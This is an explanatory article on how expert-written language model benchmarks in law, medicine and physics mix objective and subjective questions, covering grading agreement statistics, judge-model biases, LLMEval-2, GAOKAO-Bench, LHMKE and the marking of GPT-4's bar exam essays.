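# Objective and subjective questions in expert-written language model benchmarks for law, medicine and physics

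## What makes a question objective or subjective, and how grading agreement is measured

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a procedure for marking the answers. Researchers use the scores to compare models. In law, medicine and physics, people qualified in the field often write the questions, because few others can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. Many of these expert-written benchmarks contain both objective and subjective questions. An objective question has an answer key fixed in advance, so any competent marker gives the same mark. A subjective question calls for an open answer whose quality somebody has to judge, and competent markers can disagree.

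"Objective" and "subjective" describe how a question is marked, not its subject matter. A question about Kant's ethics is objective if it asks when he published the *Groundwork*. If a question about Newtonian mechanics asks for an explanation whose quality a person must judge, it is subjective. A single subject can therefore have both kinds of question, as in LLMEval-2, a benchmark that covers a dozen subjects.

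The distinction is about a century old. In 1912 and 1913 two American researchers, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott, sent copies of the same school papers to large groups of teachers, and the marks for a single geometry paper ranged from 28 to 92 out of 100. Monroe and Souders (1923), in *The Present Status of Written Examinations and Suggestions for Their Improvement*, called such marking "highly subjective", by which they meant that different teachers tend to give the same paper different marks. The College Board, which had run common essay examinations for American college entrance since 1901, heard similar complaints from its member schools in the 1920s. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace the adoption of the Scholastic Aptitude Test in 1926 to those complaints. The test had 315 multiple-choice questions and a 97-minute time limit.

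### The same knowledge, asked both ways

The same contract dispute can be used for an objective question or an open one. Suppose a grower offers a shop a hundred crates of apples, and the shop writes back that it accepts if the grower delivers free of charge. An objective question could ask what this reply counts as in English common law and list four options, with "a counter-offer" as the correct answer. The open version keeps the facts, adds that the grower then sold the apples elsewhere, and asks for advice to the shop. A good answer applies the same rule, that a reply that changes the terms is not an acceptance, and concludes that the grower broke no contract. It might also address the argument that the shop was only enquiring about delivery. Law professors may disagree about whether that argument is essential or ruled out by the facts.

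In medicine, an example is a 58-year-old man who has had crushing chest pain for forty minutes and whose electrocardiogram has the pattern typical of a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart. A multiple-choice question lists that diagnosis with three others. An open question asks for a plan for the next hour, which should include getting the blocked artery reopened urgently, giving aspirin, and taking care with nitrates, because they can make blood pressure collapse if the attack also involves the right side of the heart. Cardiologists could reasonably differ on whether an otherwise sound plan that leaves out the warning about nitrates should lose one mark or most of them.

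Physics questions can be objective or subjective. Asking for the period of a one-metre pendulum swinging through a small angle is objective, because the answer is 2.0 seconds. Asking for an explanation can be more subjective. Suppose a student releases the same pendulum from 60 degrees, measures a period of 2.15 seconds, and wants to know why the textbook formula failed. The formula holds only for small swings, and at 60 degrees the true period is about 7 percent longer than it predicts. Graders could disagree about whether "the angle was too big" is a full answer, or whether the candidate must also say why a larger angle slows the pendulum and estimate by how much.

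### From a fixed key to a single grade

Some question formats fall between multiple choice and essays, and they differ in how much the question's writers decide about grading before anyone answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the question writers set the options, the correct letter and the points. The marker only has to check which letter the model chose, and a short program can usually do that. However, a model can guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right if there are four options, or rule out the wrong options without being able to produce the right answer.

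A short-answer question has a reference answer written by an expert but no list of options. For the small swing, the reference answer would be "2.0 seconds". The marker decides whether a response is equivalent to it. "About two seconds", "2.006 s" and an unevaluated expression that works out to the same number should all pass. A program can compare numbers within a tolerance, but algebraic expressions and names of legal doctrines may need a person or another language model. The question still counts as objective because competent markers should reach the same verdict, although someone had to choose the tolerance.

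Open answers are usually graded with a rubric, a list of criteria with a point value for each. A rubric for the 60-degree pendulum question might give two points for stating that the formula assumes small swings, two for explaining why larger swings take longer and one for an estimate near 7 percent, and deduct one for blaming air resistance. The rubric's writers decide what counts and how much, and the marker decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rubric. In one, the marker scores several broad dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity, on a scale. In the other, each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement, so the marker decides only whether the answer meets it. Both kinds of criteria can apply to the final answer or to the steps that led to it, and marks for correct steps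 are called process credit.

A single overall grade leaves the most to the marker's judgment. The writers fix the scale, perhaps with a sentence describing each level, and the marker decides what matters, how much it matters and how well the answer does. Grades can therefore vary widely, even when the same person marks an essay twice. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, describe a 1969 British study in which five markers each graded fifty long essays out of 100. The marks for the same essay differed by 19 on average. At California State University, readers who graded the same two essays again a year later gave the same grade on a six-point scale only 20 percent of the time.

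A rubric addresses only some of the disagreement between graders. In 1913, Starch divided the disagreement among ten instructors who marked ten English papers by source. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) gives his figures on a scale of 100. The largest source of error, at 2.2 points, was inability to distinguish papers of nearly equal merit. Differences in the weight instructors gave to different elements of a paper contributed 2.1 points, and differences in general strictness contributed 1.0. Fixed point values directly address the differences in weighting. They help much less with distinguishing papers of similar merit, because a marker with a rubric must still judge answers that half satisfy a criterion.

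The experiments fit that reading fairly well. In 1924 a class of 55 education students marked one arithmetic paper, discussed it, and worked out a point scheme for each problem. Their marks then moved closer together. Brimi (2011), *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, reports that 73 English teachers in one school district marked the same essay out of 100 and gave it anything from 50 to 96, even though they had all had at least two days of training in the same seven traits of good writing. But each teacher had to decide how many points each trait was worth, so they had no common rubric, and the essay's topic, abortion, may also have swayed some of them. A 1986 study in Meadows and Billington's review is harder to reconcile with the view that rubrics produce agreement. Its workplace assessors had criteria that seemed highly prescriptive, yet they still varied enormously in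 what they accepted as competent.

Examiners hesitate to ask only objective questions because, as Meadows and Billington explain, a stricter marking scheme makes marks more consistent but can deny credit to a good answer that the scheme's writers did not foresee. A benchmark made only of questions with answer keys would also leave out much of a lawyer's or doctor's work, which consists of open answers.

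### What a judge model does

Marking thousands of open answers by hand is slow and expensive. Older automatic methods counted the word sequences an answer shared with a reference answer, so they failed whenever the two expressed the same meaning in different words (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*). Many benchmark makers now use judge models, which are language models that mark other models' answers. An influential early example was MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 conversations that used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge.

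A judge model receives a text prompt that normally contains the question, the answer to mark, something to mark it against (a reference answer, a single criterion or the whole rubric) and instructions about the form of the reply. It replies with text, often a few sentences of reasoning followed by a verdict in a set form, such as "met" or a number out of ten. An ordinary program then extracts the verdict and adds up the points. For a rubric with twelve criteria, the developers can put all twelve into one prompt or send twelve separate prompts, and the two methods may produce different totals.

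That is one example of a general weakness of judge models, their sensitivity to the prompt. A judge model may be more lenient when asked whether an answer "meets" a criterion than when asked whether it "fully meets" it. Judge models also tend to prefer long answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. This preference can affect an overall grade more than grades on separate criteria. But even with separate criteria, a long answer that lists every conceivable reason for a slow pendulum will include the right one, so it can still score well unless the rubric deducts points for the wrong ones.

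The third known weakness is that the judge favours answers from its own family of models, whose phrasing resembles its own. Ni and colleagues warn of a "self-referential trap" in which a model like GPT-4 confirms its own habits, and they recommend panels of specialised judges instead of one general judge.

Human markers have similar faults. In a 1935 study of 175 school compositions, errors of format and usage affected the teachers' grades more than the quality of the ideas did. The different biases of a dozen human markers will partly cancel out, but a benchmark often relies on one judge model for every answer, so any bias it has skews all the results in the same direction. This is a good reason to compare its grades with those of expert graders, who are qualified in the field and mark a sample by hand.

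### Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts

Such comparisons need a measure of agreement. *Item level examiner agreement*, a paper from the British exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, notes that without close agreement, the same mark from different examiners "cannot be assumed to mean the same thing". Several measures are in use, and they give very different numbers for the same set of marks.

Suppose two graders each judge whether the same 200 criteria are met. Both say "met" for 140 and "not met" for 20. Only the first grader says "met" for another 20, and only the second says "met" for the last 20.

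Percentage agreement is the share of decisions on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 160 out of 200, or 80 percent.

That sounds better than it is, because each grader said "met" on 160 of the 200 decisions. Two people who never read the answers, and said "met" at random 80 percent of the time, would both say "met" on 64 percent of decisions (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not met" on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree 68 percent of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

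kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means the graders agreed perfectly, 0 means they agreed as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that.

Macro-F1, a measure from machine learning, handles the lopsided verdicts in another way. The F1 for each verdict is twice the number of decisions on which both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the two graders' counts of that verdict. (This is equivalent to the usual definition, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) F1 is 280 / (160 + 160) = 0.875 for "met" and 40 / (40 + 40) = 0.50 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.69, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

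The same 200 decisions yield 80 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.375 and a macro-F1 of 0.69, because chance alone gives a different score on each measure. The two random graders who never read anything would score 68 percent on agreement, 0 on kappa and 0.50 on macro-F1. Each of the three results is three eighths of the way from its chance score to a perfect score. (The match is exact because the two graders being compared said "met" equally often.) If one benchmark's developers report a macro-F1 of 0.69 for their judge model and another's report a kappa of 0.375, the two judges could be equally good, even though the first number is nearly twice the second.

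Using the same statistic everywhere would help but would not solve the problem, because every such statistic also depends on how common each verdict is. Each of the three pairs of graders below agrees on 80 percent of 200 decisions.

| Pair of graders | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Split | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 140 | 20 | 20 and 20 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.69 |
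| "Met" and "not met" equally common | 80 | 80 | 20 and 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Second grader says "met" every time | 160 | 0 | 40 and 0 | 80% | 0 | 0.44 |

The last row is the most concerning. A judge model that approved everything would match the expert on four out of five decisions if the expert approved four out of five, and percentage agreement alone would not reveal the problem. The middle row shows that kappa can be higher for a benchmark whose answers meet about half their criteria than for one whose answers meet most of them, even when the graders agree equally often.

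### Agreement on marks

When the mark is a number, it matters how far apart two graders are. Ordinary kappa treats grades of 1 and 2 as just as serious a disagreement as grades of 1 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a gap of one grade has a penalty of 1 and a gap of four has a penalty of 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the total expected by chance. For example, if two graders each award the grades 1, 2 and 3 thirty times across ninety essays and agree on seventy, ordinary kappa is 0.67 however far apart their grades are on the other twenty. Weighted kappa is 0.83 if those twenty are all one grade apart and 0.33 if they are all two grades apart.

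Correlation measures how closely two graders' marks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one grader gives every answer ten marks fewer than the other, the correlation is still 1. Correlation may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but it is no use for deciding who passes. This distinction explains some of the old disagreement over how consistently teachers mark. Brookhart and colleagues list three early studies that found teachers more consistent than Starch and Elliott had. One of them, from 1930, relies on correlations. A typical teacher's marks correlated with the average mark at 0.946 in algebra and 0.917 in English. In a 1928 study, 57 teachers varied widely in the marks they gave each paper but still ranked the papers reliably.

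Two sets of marks can correlate very highly and still produce different grades. In a 1992 study that Meadows and Billington describe, moderators re-marked English and mathematics coursework. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, yet about a fifth of the candidates would have received a different grade. High percentage agreement does not guarantee a high correlation either. The same review mentions two judges who agreed 96 percent of the time but whose scores correlated at only 0.39.

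Mean absolute error is the average gap between two graders' marks, ignoring which of them is higher. The 19 marks in the 1969 essay study are an example. The measure is easy to understand, and it detects a grader who is always ten marks too low. Unlike the other measures, it is best at 0. It also depends on the scale, so an error of 0.5 on a ten-point scale is equivalent to an error of 5 on a 100-point scale. But if nearly all the answers deserve about 60, a judge model that gives every answer 60 will have a small error even though it cannot tell good answers from bad.

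Agreement on single criteria also shouldn't be compared directly with agreement on whole exams, because random errors partly cancel when marks are added up. On the three papers of a 1976 English A level, the British school-leaving exam, the original marks and a second marking correlated at 0.73, 0.85 and 0.76, but the subject totals correlated at 0.91. A judge model can likewise be unreliable on individual criteria and still look reliable on the final score.

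A judge model's agreement with experts should be reported alongside the experts' agreement with one another on the same answers. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. If two experts have a kappa of 0.4 with each other, a judge model with a kappa of 0.375 with each of them does about as well as another expert would, but if the experts' kappa is 0.9, the same model is not fit to replace either of them.

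## Mixed question sets across school and university subjects: LLMEval-2, GAOKAO-Bench and LHMKE

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese researchers published three benchmarks that combined objective and subjective questions in the same subjects. LLMEval-2 and GAOKAO-Bench came from Fudan University in Shanghai, and LHMKE came from Tianjin University. Better-known Chinese benchmarks of the time, such as C-Eval, used only multiple-choice questions. The models tested are now several generations old, and LLMEval-2 and GAOKAO-Bench have successors with different designs. The results still help readers estimate how much of a score came from the marking, because the same models answered both kinds of question, and both people and GPT-4 marked some of the same open answers.

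### Questions and marks in LLMEval-2

LLMEval-2 has 480 questions in twelve subjects, including law, medicine, physics and optics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMEval*, recruited twelve students, one from each subject, to write them, so the questions are expert-written only in a loose sense. The researchers tested twenty models in June and July 2023.

Their paper describes the mix of questions in two ways. In one passage, there are equal numbers of objective and subjective questions, while in another, each subject has about 25–30 objective and 10–15 subjective questions. The second description fits the results better. GPT-4 also marked the answers, and the average marks it gave, printed to three decimals, are consistent with whole-number marks on 304 objective and 176 subjective questions, or roughly 25 and 15 per subject.

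Ecosyste.ms' *LLMEVAL-2 Chinese large Language Model evaluation II*, a software index's copy of the project notes, gives one objective and one subjective question from chemistry. The objective question asks for the equation for the industrial production of chlorine. In the subjective one, a university student asks for advice on how to learn organic chemistry well, and a chemist would have no great advantage in marking the answers.

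An objective question is worth 5 points: 3 for a correct answer and 2 for an explanation without errors. Only the 3 points for the answer are strictly objective, because someone has to judge the explanation. A subjective question is worth 14 points: 5 for accuracy and 3 each for informativeness, fluency and logical coherence.

### How the points change the ranking

Suppose a subject has 28 objective and 12 subjective questions. The objective questions are worth 28 × 5 = 140 points and the subjective ones 12 × 14 = 168, for a total of 308. The subjective questions make up 30 percent of the set but carry about 55 percent of the points. With equal numbers of each kind, they would carry 74 percent. With 304 objective and 176 subjective questions, they carry 62 percent.

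The published totals fit that last figure. GPT-4 earned 81 percent of the objective points and 90 percent of the subjective points from human graders, and its total of 86.7 lies a little over 60 percent of the way from 81 to 90. The match is only approximate because the total is the average of twelve subject percentages.

The weights affect which model looks better. The table below lists the top six models by human marks, and the final column recalculates each total with every question weighted equally.

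| Model | Objective points earned | Subjective points earned | Published total | Total if every question counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 85% | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Xunfei-Xinghuo | 73% | 81% | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 69% | 83% | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| MiniMax-abab5 | 67% | 84% | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| New Bing | 76% | 79% | 77.3 | 76.7 |

New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, rises from sixth place to third. It was second only to GPT-4 on the objective questions but fell behind on the open ones, mainly because its answers gave too little information. The nearly threefold weight on open questions looks like a by-product of scoring them on four criteria and objective questions on two. Neither ranking is definitive, though, because a benchmark's makers could reasonably choose that weighting on purpose.

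Some of those extra points did little to distinguish the models. Fluency accounts for 3 of the 14, and every model's average fluency score fell between 2.57 and 2.90. The lowest possible score for fluency, informativeness and coherence was one star out of three each, so even a useless answer received about 3 points. This helps explain why the weakest of the twenty models still scored 63 in total.

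### GPT-4's marks compared with human marks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people less on subjective questions than on objective ones. They found large gaps between GPT-4 and people on 12.98 percent of objective answers and 37.05 percent of subjective ones, although "large" means something different in each figure.

| Kind of question | Criterion and maximum | Gap that counts as large | Share of answers |
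|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Correctness, 3 points | 3 or more | 12.98% |
| Objective | Explanation, 2 points | 1 or more | 24.98% |
| Subjective | Accuracy, 5 points | 2 or more | 37.05% |
| Subjective | Accuracy, 5 points | 4 or more | 6.99% |

A gap of 3 is the largest possible on a three-point criterion. For accuracy, graders chose among "completely wrong", "partially correct" and "completely correct", so a gap of 2 out of 5 is about one level. The 37.05 percent therefore includes every case where one marker rated an answer completely correct and the other rated it partially correct. This disagreement can't arise on objective questions because they have no middle level.

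The last row, which counts answers that one marker called completely right and the other completely wrong, is the closer match to the objective figure. On that measure GPT-4 did better on the subjective questions, at 6.99 percent against 12.98 percent on the objective ones. This comparison is also imperfect, because an unsure marker can choose the middle level for an open answer but not for an objective one. The results support only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 and the human graders were at least one level apart on accuracy for more than a third of open answers.

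The average marks are better evidence that open answers were harder for GPT-4 to mark. For accuracy on subjective questions, GPT-4 gave all twenty models higher marks than the human graders did, by an average of 0.31 points out of 5, or about 6 percent of the scale. For correctness on objective questions, it marked thirteen models higher and seven lower, and the average difference was about 1 percent of the scale. GPT-4 did not noticeably favour itself, since it raised its own accuracy mark by 0.29, close to the average. The largest increase was for CIIC-Zhigong, which received 3.07 for accuracy from human graders and 4.08 from GPT-4. Such differences changed the rankings in the middle of the table. Anthropic's Claude came seventh with human graders and third with GPT-4.

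The researchers also gave human graders a short reference answer as a hint for each question with a definite answer. When they removed these hints in a separate experiment, the marks were 9.79 percent higher on average, most likely because graders who didn't know the answer missed factual errors in fluent text. This suggests that any benchmark that hires graders from outside the field can partly make up for their lack of expertise by giving them reference answers.

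The paper's often-repeated figures on length bias come from LLMEval-1, an earlier set of 453 everyday questions in 17 task types, such as translation, poetry and coding. When two answers to the same question differed in length by at least 300 characters, GPT-4 preferred the longer one 78.8 percent of the time and human markers did so 51.4 percent of the time. But people declared a draw in 39.8 percent of those comparisons and GPT-4 in only 7.6 percent. Leaving out the draws, both chose the longer answer about 85 percent of the time. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the conclusion Zhang, Zhang and colleagues drew from them, that GPT-4 is more biased towards length than people are. The longer answers may also often have been better.

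### GAOKAO-Bench: exam questions and teachers' marks

GAOKAO-Bench consists of questions from the 2010–2022 papers of the Gaokao, China's national university entrance examination, so professional examiners wrote them and teachers already had established ways of marking them. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 1,781 objective and 1,030 subjective questions in subjects from Chinese and mathematics to physics and politics.

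GAOKAO-Bench counts a question as subjective if it needs a human marker, which is a looser test than whether competent markers could disagree. Its 1,030 subjective questions include 218 fill-in-the-blank items, such as mathematical results and missing lines from famous literary passages. Most of these have a fixed answer, so about a fifth of the "subjective" questions are closer to objective ones.

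For the multiple-choice questions, a program checked the model's final choice against the answer key and ignored the reasoning. For the subjective questions, two teachers marked each answer on both its reasoning and its result, and the final score was the average of their marks. The paper doesn't report how closely the teachers agreed, so there is no measure of human agreement to compare the judge model against.

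Models generally did worse on the subjective questions. The better of two GPT-4 versions earned 72 percent of the objective marks and 52 percent of the subjective marks. In science-stream mathematics, its score fell from 54 percent on objective questions to 24 percent on subjective ones, presumably because the subjective questions require a chain of correct steps and offer no options to choose from. Biology was the main exception, with four of the five models scoring higher on the subjective questions.

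To make the overall result comparable to a real exam, Zhang, Li and colleagues multiplied the percentage score for each type of question by the points that type carries in the Gaokao, then added up the subjects for a total out of 750. This avoids LLMEval-2's accidental weights, since the exam authorities chose the points, but the number of questions behind each point varies widely. The benchmark's nine open chemistry questions carry 50 points, or 5.6 each, while its 150 multiple-choice biology questions carry 27, or 0.18 each, so one harsh mark on a chemistry answer can cancel out thirty correct biology answers.

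### GPT-4-turbo as a Gaokao examiner

Teachers also wrote marking criteria that divided each reference answer into scoring points. Zhang, Li and colleagues then asked GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, to mark the model's response and give reasons, using the question, the reference answer and the criteria.

For example, a geography question asks for ways to protect the ancient Fengyan rice terraces while opening them to tourists. The criteria list measures such as repairing old buildings, teaching visitors about conservation and limiting their numbers, and award 10 points for any three. ChatGPT suggested four measures: managing visitors, putting up educational boards, limiting numbers, and building facilities such as car parks and toilets. GPT-4-turbo gave them 3, 3, 2 and 2 points, for a total of 10. The total is defensible, but GPT-4-turbo did not follow the criteria, because it split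 the points among four measures when three were enough. It also accepted car parks and toilets as meeting the requirement that new facilities blend into the landscape, which a strict teacher might not.

Across all subjective questions, the rank correlation between GPT-4-turbo's marks and the teachers' was 0.83 to 0.86, depending on whose answers it was marking. When GPT-4-turbo marked without the teachers' criteria, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.82, so the criteria improved agreement only slightly. If the researchers correlated raw points, part of the agreement may come from differences in how much the questions were worth, because any marker gives more points on a 15-point question than on a 4-point one.

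Zhang, Li and colleagues report these correlations by model, not by subject. The only comparison between fields comes from the total exam scores for the two streams Gaokao candidates choose between.

| Model that answered | Sciences, teachers | Sciences, GPT-4-turbo | Humanities, teachers | Humanities, GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 434 | 428 | 480 | 523 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 447 | 440 | 485 | 535 |
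| GPT-3.5 | 300 | 314 | 368 | 408 |
| ERNIE-Bot | 333 | 348 | 397 | 436 |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo | 274 | 262 | 306 | 328 |

In the sciences, GPT-4-turbo marked within 15 points of the teachers, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In the humanities, it always marked higher, by 22 to 50 points. Both streams include Chinese and English, so the difference must come from the other subjects, which are politics, history, geography and one mathematics paper in the humanities, and physics, chemistry, biology and another mathematics paper in the sciences. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that science answers have more explicit scoring points, while a humanities marker has to decide whether a differently worded sentence means the same as the one in the criteria. The terraces example fits that explanation.

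The GAOKAO-Bench paper describes the deviation in the humanities as around 5 percent of the total score. This makes the marking of the open answers look more reliable than it was, because the total includes 350 points for multiple-choice questions, on which the two sets of marks are identical. The deviation averages nearly 10 percent of the other 400 points.

### LHMKE: why open questions produced higher scores

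*LHMKE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) collected 7,884 objective and 2,581 subjective questions from Chinese exams in 30 subjects. The exams range from primary school mathematics to postgraduate entrance exams in law and medicine and qualifying exams for accountants and fire engineers. The paper tested eleven Chinese models, using GPT-4 to mark answers to the subjective questions out of ten against a reference answer.

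Most of the models scored higher on the subjective questions, the opposite of the usual pattern in GAOKAO-Bench. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the subjective questions were easier, because open answers, unlike multiple-choice answers, can earn partial marks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model half understands ten topics. On ten open questions it might earn 4 points out of 10 each time, scoring 40 percent without giving one complete answer. On ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, it would score about 25 percent by guessing if its knowledge didn't help it tell the options apart, and about 50 percent if it could rule out two wrong options each time. Its open-question score could therefore be higher or lower than its multiple-choice score, depending on the wrong options and the marking scheme. Even an identical score of 40 percent could reflect ten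 incomplete answers on the open questions but four right and six wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions.

Partial credit can't be the whole explanation, though, because the teachers who marked GAOKAO-Bench also gave it, and the scores there were lower. Two other features of LHMKE have a similar effect.

The first is a lenient judge, GPT-4. Liu and colleagues asked three postgraduate students to mark 100 of the open answers, and their average mark was 2.76 out of 10, little more than half of GPT-4's average of 5.0 on the same answers. GPT-4 gave the higher marks even though it had strict instructions, including a maximum of 5 for a partly correct answer and 0 for a clear factual error. Without those rules, its average was 6.83.

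The second is a difference in level. School exams supplied 59 percent of the subjective questions but only 26 percent of the objective ones, and most of the models did better on school exams than on the other exams. If Liu and colleagues pooled the questions of each kind, they were comparing mostly school-level open questions with mostly university-level and professional multiple-choice questions. In that case the open questions may really have been easier, because of their level rather than their format.

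On the same 100 answers, GPT-4's marks had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human marks when it had the strict rules and 0.73 when it did not. The version without the rules therefore ranked the answers slightly more like the human markers did, although its average mark was further from theirs. ROUGE-1, an older word-matching method, had an average of 2.74, almost exactly the human figure, but a correlation of only 0.40.

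The three student graders often disagreed. Liu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the marks was below 3 for 79 of the 100 answers and interpret this as similar scoring. But marks of 2, 5 and 7 out of 10 have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a value below 3 can still reflect quite serious disagreement. All three students gave the same mark to 23 answers, of which 22 got zero and one got full marks. They never all gave the same partial mark, although partial credit is the main attraction of open questions.

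### What replaced the mixed sets

GAOKAO-Bench's updates with questions from 2023 onwards dropped open questions and kept only multiple choice, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GAOKAO-Bench*, a copy of the project's notes. A plausible reason is the high cost of human marking, which Zhang, Li and colleagues list among their limitations. Teachers marked answers again in a separate project, *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), which tested only models released before the exam date, so that the questions could not have been in their training data. It found that the models' scores depended less on question difficulty than expected, and varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. It also found inconsistencies in the grading compared with that of human candidates.

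LLMEval's general benchmark kept some open questions but stopped scoring them as a separate kind. Its next edition appeared in August 2025 as *LLMEval-3* (2025) and, with more models, in July 2026 as Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *LLMEval-Fair* (2026). It has about 220,000 questions from Chinese university exams, and each model answers a random 1,000 of them. The researchers converted every question into a single question-and-answer format. They split questions about a long text into true-or-false statements and turned each option of a multiple-choice question into a separate question. For example, a problem about a binary tree becomes four questions, each asking whether one number (39, 52, 111 or 119) is the right answer, so a model that always replied "false" would be right on three of the four.

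GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gives each answer a single mark from 0 to 3. A wrong answer can earn 1 point if the explanation is partly reasonable, and a right answer earns 2 or 3, depending on the explanation. The mark therefore combines correctness and explanation quality, which were previously scored separately. Open questions, such as requests to explain a term, are marked on the same scale, without separate points for fluency or informativeness. On this scale, GPT-4o's agreement with human experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.907. The leading models of 2025 scored around 90 out of 100, which makes it hard to distinguish between them.

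LLMEval's *Comprehensive Evaluation for Large Language Models* lists another edition, LLMEval-Logic, as a 2026 release. This benchmark combines answers checked by a logic-solving program with handwritten rubrics for translating ordinary language into logical formulas. The strongest model got 37.5 percent of the hard items right.

The medical edition, *LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), still has both open and multiple-choice questions. Most of its 2,996 questions, which come from health records and clinical scenarios, are open. For three of its five categories, experts wrote checklists of core and secondary requirements for the judge model to use. People marked the longer written answers on five dimensions, including safety and usefulness.

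The main result is a usability rate, the share of answers good enough to be of real medical value. LLMEval's *Leaderboard* sets the threshold at 4 out of 5 for automatic marks and 5 out of 7 for human marks on the written answers. Because each answer is counted only as usable or not, a question with a longer marking scale does not carry more weight, whereas it did in LLMEval-2. But an answer just below the threshold counts the same as a dangerous one. LLMEval reports 92.36 percent agreement between people and the judge model, not corrected for chance.

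## The American bar exam: how GPT-4's essays were marked

Professional exams are another source of question sets that mix objective and subjective questions, and their examiners have already decided how many points each part is worth. Nearly every American state requires law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day test from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). Half of its 400 points come from objective questions and half from subjective ones.

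| Part | Questions | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

The essays test knowledge of the law in subjects such as contracts and evidence. For the practical tasks, candidates get the law in a small library of statutes and cases, along with a file of facts, and write something a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo. Generally only the total counts, so a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, most commonly at 270.

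Most states mark the essays on a six-point scale. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) describes the official procedure. Graders are trained and receive a point sheet from the people who drafted the question. Before the real marking starts, they all blindly rank and then grade the same 30 essays, to check that they give similar essays the same grade.

Examiners then scale the essay marks to the MBE. If the candidates average 142 on the MBE with a standard deviation of 17, they convert the essay marks to roughly the same average and spread. A candidate whose essays are one standard deviation above average gets about 159, whether the graders were generous or harsh. An essay score therefore measures how a candidate did relative to the other candidates.

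### How the researchers marked GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10%" of candidates. The reported score was 298 out of 400. Two law professors had run the simulation with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company. The final version of their paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 297: 157 for the MBE, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks.

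A program marked the multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 averaged 75.7 percent correct over repeated runs, compared with 68 percent for the average student and 49.2 percent for an early version of ChatGPT.

The essays and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the answers together, debating each grade and trying to err on the strict side. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", which state bars publish from real candidates' papers.

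GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks, and its essay grades ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence. One evidence question was about whether a detective could testify as an expert on gangs. GPT-4 discussed all four requirements of the federal rule on expert testimony, while ChatGPT missed one and began discussing a different rule.

### The dispute over percentiles

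OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4, and the NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the exam. In a footnote to the March 2023 draft of their paper, Katz and colleagues converted the score to a percentile using a chart from a recent exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that was the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

Martínez objected that most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart available.

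Even the July figure includes people retaking the exam, about 23 percent of candidates nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only, Martínez had to estimate their scores, which he assumed followed a bell curve. Their average on the MBE was 143.8. Because examiners scale the essays to match, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from the share of first-time candidates who fail in New York:

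standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z, calculated from the failure rate, is the number of standard deviations from the average to the pass mark, and is negative when the pass mark is below the average. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it ahead of 62 percent of first-time candidates.

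Finally, he compared GPT-4 only with people who passed. He estimates that 62 percent of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 31 percent score below 270. Removing those below 270 leaves the 69 percent who passed. Those who passed but scored below GPT-4 are 31 percent of all first-time candidates (62 − 31), or 45 percent of those who passed (31/69). The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300.

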